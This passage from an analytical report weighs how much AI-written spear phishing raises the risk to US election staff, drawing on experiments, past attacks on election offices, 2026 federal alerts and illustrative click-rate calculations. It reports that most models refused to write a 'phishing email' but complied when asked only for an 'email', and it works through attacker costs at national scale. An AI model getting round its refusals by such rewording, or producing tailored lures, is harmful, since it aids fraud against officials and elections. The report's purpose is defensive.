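The AI systems differed as well. Heiding and colleagues used two of the strongest models of 2024, told their tool each volunteer's affiliation and field, and let it search until it had enough material. Czybik and colleagues started with only an email address and used small open models that run on a single graphics card. They chose these models because an attacker might want to avoid leaving traces with an AI company, and because the university had strict privacy requirements. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles.

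For these reasons Czybik and colleagues call their click rates a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The weakness of the models is a good argument for this, and the argument has become stronger as models have improved. They also point to the advance warning and the university's regular training, but these presumably lowered the click rates for human-written emails too, so they are little help in judging which writer is better. Letting the emails past the spam filter would, if anything, have raised the rates. The researchers treat the 24.2% click rate for the person's emails as an upper bound for better models, but one person spending seven minutes per email doesn't show the most that people or AI can achieve.

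GPT-4 matched a professional in *Lateral Phishing*, where neither writer had personal facts to use. The small models' trouble with long profiles also suggests that they fell behind more in choosing and using facts than in writing plausible prose. If so, stronger models could close much of the gap. Testing this would require giving a current model and a skilled person the same information about each target, which none of these studies did.

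### Defences outside the text

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against phishing should not focus on the text of the email. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they accept that LLMs can use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a person, and say their own small tests confirmed this. But they write that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email doesn't have access to, so they argue that a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

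Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email", but most of those complied when asked for an "email". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the best defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Their argument is about where to put defences, so it could hold even if AI makes phishing more common or more effective.

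There is some evidence that an email's wording matters less than the address it comes from. In *Lateral Phishing*, 34 of the 463 people who had entered data answered a questionnaire about why. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement that the internal address had influenced their trust at 4.77 on average, compared with 3.43 for the email's urgency. An attacker has to take over an account to send from such an address, however well the email is written.

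Filters are less reassuring, because they miss some phishing. The university in *Lateral Phishing* automatically detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, but another 934 got through and led to incidents. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through TU Braunschweig's commercial spam filter, it flagged one of 3,949. However, the links in those emails led to a harmless training page, so a filter that followed them would have found nothing malicious.

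An AI can vary the text of every email at almost no cost, but the attacker still needs addresses to send from. Czybik and colleagues note that the university could have blocked their campaign by its sender names once it spotted the pattern. An attacker can switch senders, though, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that replacing overused domains costs only about one cent per email.

RWS Magazine's *Hoxhunt ChatGPT/Cybersecurity Research Score* reports that people with more experience of Hoxhunt's training were less likely to fall for phishing emails, whether written by humans or AI. But Hoxhunt sells the training, and training made little difference in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues.

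Czybik and colleagues put more weight on limiting the damage after someone clicks. They recommend multifactor authentication, accounts with only the access people need, and networks divided so that an intruder cannot move freely. These measures work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email, so Kovar's "probably fine" is most plausible for organisations that have them. An organisation that relies mainly on staff to spot suspicious messages is more exposed. Staff at TU Braunschweig had been told to expect phishing, but those with public information available about them still clicked on the AI's tailored emails nearly twice as often as on generic ones.

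## What the evidence implies for election staff

The main experiments tested university staff and university volunteers, including students. Other workplace trials covered a hospital, several companies and another university. No published experiment appears to have sent test phishing emails to an election office, so any estimate of how often election staff would click has to rely on click rates from people in other jobs.

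The closest research is on politicians. For *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) generated emails to more than 600 British members of parliament (MPs). A script collected the Wikipedia page of every MP elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 condensed each page into a biography. An LLM then wrote an email from an invented constituent asking the MP to read an attached report. One sample by GPT-4 mentioned the MP's languages, work with communities in Central Asia and trade union family. Each email cost between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, and Hazell, who had no formal background in cybersecurity, completed the main steps in a few hours. Hazell sent none of the emails, so the study shows that they are cheap to produce but not whether anyone would fall for them.

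Hazell also makes an economic argument that may apply more to election offices than to parliament. An attacker who has to research each target by hand will pick the most valuable ones, but one who can personalise emails cheaply has reason to write to less valuable targets too. AI could therefore raise the risk more for a small-town clerk, who probably wasn't worth half an hour of a spy's time before, than for a state's chief election official, who always was.

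### Phishing of election offices before LLMs

Human-written phishing was apparently enough to get into a Florida county's network in 2016. Shortly before that year's presidential election, Russian military intelligence sent spear phishing emails to more than 120 accounts used by Florida county election officials, according to the 2019 report by Special Counsel Robert Mueller. An attached Word document contained malicious software. According to the 2018 US indictment of the Russian officers, the sender's address imitated an election supplier's and the documents carried the supplier's logo. The FBI believed that the emails got the Russians into the network of at least one county government, though Mueller's office did not verify this. Google's *Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Elections* lists the Russian group Sandworm as suspected of targeting several states' election infrastructure that year.

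The Russians didn't need facts about individual officials for their lure, because a message from a familiar supplier suited all of them. An LLM would therefore have saved the Russians very little work. The human-written email in Heiding and colleagues' study worked in a similar way, making one well-chosen offer to a group of similar people.

The second case shows that people tried to phish election staff, but not that they succeeded. *FBI Releases PIN on Phishing Campaign against U.S. Election Officials* (2022), a notice from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes invoice-themed emails that could steal officials' passwords. The first known emails went out on 5 October 2021 to election officials and the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include most states' chief election officials. SecurityWeek reports that one of the two sending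 addresses was a compromised government account. Two weeks later, senders posing as US businesses emailed county election employees and sent fake invoices to an election official, according to Vumetric's *FBI warns election officials of credential phishing attacks* (2022). Executive Gov reports that the emails reached officials in at least nine states and that their timing suggested coordination.

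Reed (2022) points out that the FBI did not state whether the senders had compromised any systems. The association said none of its staff had clicked on the attachment. Nobody can say whether this campaign was "adequate" without knowing how many emails went out or how many people typed in a password.

Attackers who get into an office's network must also take further steps to affect an election. In October 2022, CISA and the FBI said they had no reporting to suggest that cyber activity had ever stopped a registered voter from voting, compromised a ballot or made registration records inaccurate (CISA, 2022). According to the fuller text in HSToday, the attempts they had tracked stayed local, and defenders blocked them or limited the damage. So human-written phishing may have been good enough to get attackers in, but the later steps, which better emails do not make easier, may have held them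 back.

Personalised phishing is also only a small part of the malicious email that election offices receive. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* describes most malicious email campaigns as opportunistic, using the same methods on every industry. Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence business, has seen attackers target campaigns, parties and the media more often than election systems.

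### Warnings and attacks in 2026

On 16 October 2026 the FBI and CISA issued an alert about phishing of election and campaign officials (listed by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center). According to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), the agencies warned that attackers may use AI to write emails and texts that seem to come from election authorities or campaigns. A blogger's summary, Mchunu's *Election Officials Flagged as High-Value Targets in New Federal Cyber Alert* (2026), says that AI removes the language mistakes that often give phishing away, as the NCSC did in January 2024. Neither account of the alert mentions an election office that fell for an AI-written message.

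In *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), a notice from the day before, the FBI states more firmly that scammers use AI to produce realistic voices, images and messages that impersonate candidates, campaigns and government bodies. But the victims it describes are donors and voters, such as people who follow a link to a fake voter registration page.

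In the closest documented case involving officials, which the FBI described in 2025, attackers used AI to pose as senior US officials. Many of their targets were current or former senior federal and state officials, according to techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*. The attackers built rapport before sending a link, which in some cases led to a site that stole passwords. The article does not mention election staff.

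Election Day, 3 November 2026, seems to have been fairly quiet. An election security centre reported limited threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). No AI-written phishing attack on election staff appears to have become public by early December.

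That absence is weak evidence that none took place. The recipient of a phishing email usually cannot tell whether an AI wrote it, and a stolen password may go unnoticed for months. Disclosure is also slow. The FBI warned about the October 2021 invoice emails five months later, in March 2022, and the public learned of the FBI's belief about the Florida county network in April 2019, more than two years after the attack.

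### Public information about staff

Election staff are easier to research than most people. Public records laws generally make US government employees' names and job titles available, and election offices publish contact details so that voters can reach them. By contrast, Czybik and colleagues found public information for only about half the staff at TU Braunschweig.

Names and job titles may not help an attacker much, though. In *Engineered Persuasion*, a survey of 180 US workers, people chose to open the link in 31.9% of emails that mentioned only their workplace. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36.4%, and adding their responsibilities left it at 36.3%. Both rates are close enough to 31.9% that the difference could be due to chance. The rate rose clearly, to 43.0%, only when the emails also mentioned a colleague and a shared project.

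An attacker could also find some of these details in public, since a county website may list the whole office and board minutes may describe a new ballot-tracking system. But the people in the survey supplied the details, so the AI started with accurate facts, while an attacker has to work out who is involved in what. One person in the survey became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any, and another noticed a reference to an events team that did not exist. Election duties differ from state to state, so an LLM that guessed what a county clerk does could easily make similar mistakes.

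Personal details in a phishing email may also make people less likely to report it. When survey participants rejected the link, they chose to report the email 37% of the time at the lowest level of detail and 28% at the highest. They chose to delete it 14% of the time at the lowest level and 20% at the highest. These choices were hypothetical, but if election staff behaved the same way, their office would get fewer warnings about the emails most likely to fool them.

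### Mail from strangers

Workers in the survey often judged an email by whether that kind of request would normally come by email. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 gave it as a reason for suspicion, for instance because a colleague would have phoned or used Microsoft Teams. Election staff can rely on this less, because voters, candidates, journalists and suppliers all email them, often for the first time. A public records request from a stranger, with a form attached, is routine. The Center for Internet Security notes that election staff receive a large number of emails with links and attachments.

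This probably makes election staff easier to phish, but it helps human writers as well as AI. One believable records request could go to thousands of offices without any personal details, just as one supplier's logo served for all the Florida counties. Attackers had already used election-specific lures by 2024, according to *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024) from E-ISAC, FB-ISAO and WaterISAC, three organisations that share information about threats. If such lures work well, personalisation has less room to improve on them than it had at the German university, where the generic emails were a password reset and a staff survey.

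### An illustration for a single office

The size of an office affects how much the quality of an email matters. Suppose everyone in an office receives one email and clicks at the rates from the German trial, independently of their colleagues.

| Email | Click rate | Chance of at least one click, office of 3 | Chance of at least one click, office of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.9% | 17% | 70% |
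| Spear phishing by AI | 10.4% | 28% | 89% |
| Spear phishing by a person | 24.2% | 56% | Over 99% |

In the larger office, a generic email already has a good chance of getting a click, which supports the sceptics. In the office of three, a generic email will probably fail, so an attacker has much more to gain from a better one. On these figures, an intelligence service targeting one small office would do better to have a person write the email, because using AI would save a few minutes' work but halve the chance of success. A stronger model than the small ones in the German trial might remove that disadvantage.

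The figure for human-written emails is the least certain, because only 99 people received them. Its 95% confidence interval implies a chance of between about 43% and 71% for the office of three. It is also doubtful that the three people would act independently, as the calculation assumes. People who share a room can ask each other about an odd message, and one person's suspicion may protect the other two.

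A click may not give the attacker a password, either. In *Lateral Phishing*, about 44% of those who clicked also entered data. If the same share did so here, the chance that at least one person in the office of three would enter data is about 8% for generic phishing, 13% for phishing by AI and 29% for phishing by a human.

### An illustration for the whole country

The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions by the usual count. The federal Election Assistance Commission's survey covers about 6,500, and the totals differ mainly in how they treat states where counties and towns share election work. As a second illustration, suppose an attacker wants to send a tailored email to 10,000 officials, about one per jurisdiction on the higher count.

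Writing 10,000 emails by hand would take about 1,170 hours at the German researcher's pace of seven minutes per email, or about 5,670 hours at the 34 minutes that Heiding and colleagues measured. Once someone had built the tool, generating them with AI would cost $300 to $400, or three to four cents per email.

A state can put twenty people on the work full time, and they would finish in about a week and a half at the faster pace or seven weeks at the slower one. A lone attacker would need about seven months or nearly three years at the same paces, and the election might be over by then. For that attacker, the realistic alternative to AI is generic phishing. At the rates in the German trial, 10,000 generic emails would get about 590 clicks and 10,000 AI emails about 1,040, so AI would add about 450 clicks for less than a dollar each. This fits the NCSC's table of uplift, in which novices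 gain more at phishing than capable states do.

However, few attackers need to write to every election office. In a 40-hour week, a person writing by hand at the faster pace could reach about 340 officials and expect around 80 clicks. That is enough for a criminal who wants to hold any one office's files to ransom, if clicks regularly lead to access. If most accounts are well protected and only one click in 100 leads to access, the week of writing by hand has slightly more than an even chance of producing any break-in, while the AI campaign can expect about ten. AI therefore matters most to a small attacker who is searching many offices for the few with weak protection, or who wants to disrupt many at once.

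### Account protection and federal support

Account protection affects these results more than the email's wording does. According to Mchunu, the October alert recommended phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as a security key, along with spam filters, labels on external email and accounts limited to the access each person needs. CISA's advice to election organisations, which HSToday reproduced, also covers attacks that need no email, such as trying common passwords on many accounts or reusing passwords from earlier breaches. Multifactor authentication helps against those too. But even on a protected account, a click can show the attacker that the address is in use and worth another attempt.

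Small offices are less likely to have a security specialist who can set this up, and they now get less federal help. *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cut about 1,000 employees from CISA and $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of them dedicated to helping state and local election officials. On 24 September 2026, CISA published a plan for protecting the midterms, but officials called such efforts too little, too late, and some had already paid for private services. *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNN's finding that the channels through which the federal government warns election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016.

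The loss of those channels matters most for mass campaigns, where AI gives the largest advantage. TU Braunschweig could have spotted and blocked the test campaign because one IT department could see thousands of the emails. If 10,000 election offices receive one email each, no office sees a pattern unless someone collects their reports and warns the rest. States have started to build their own defence networks, according to *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026). Sharing reports helps less against a foreign government that sends one office a manually written email, because there may be no other recipients to warn.

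Federal warnings also depend on election officials trusting the sender. Lyngaas and Perez report for CNN that after the FBI sent top state election officials a standard email offering to discuss support for the midterms, some federal officials feared that state and local administrators' distrust of even routine FBI moves could hinder cooperation. Wariness of unexpected federal email helps when the email is fake but can delay the response to a real warning. Phoning the agency on a number the office already has would settle whether a message is genuine, however well written it is.
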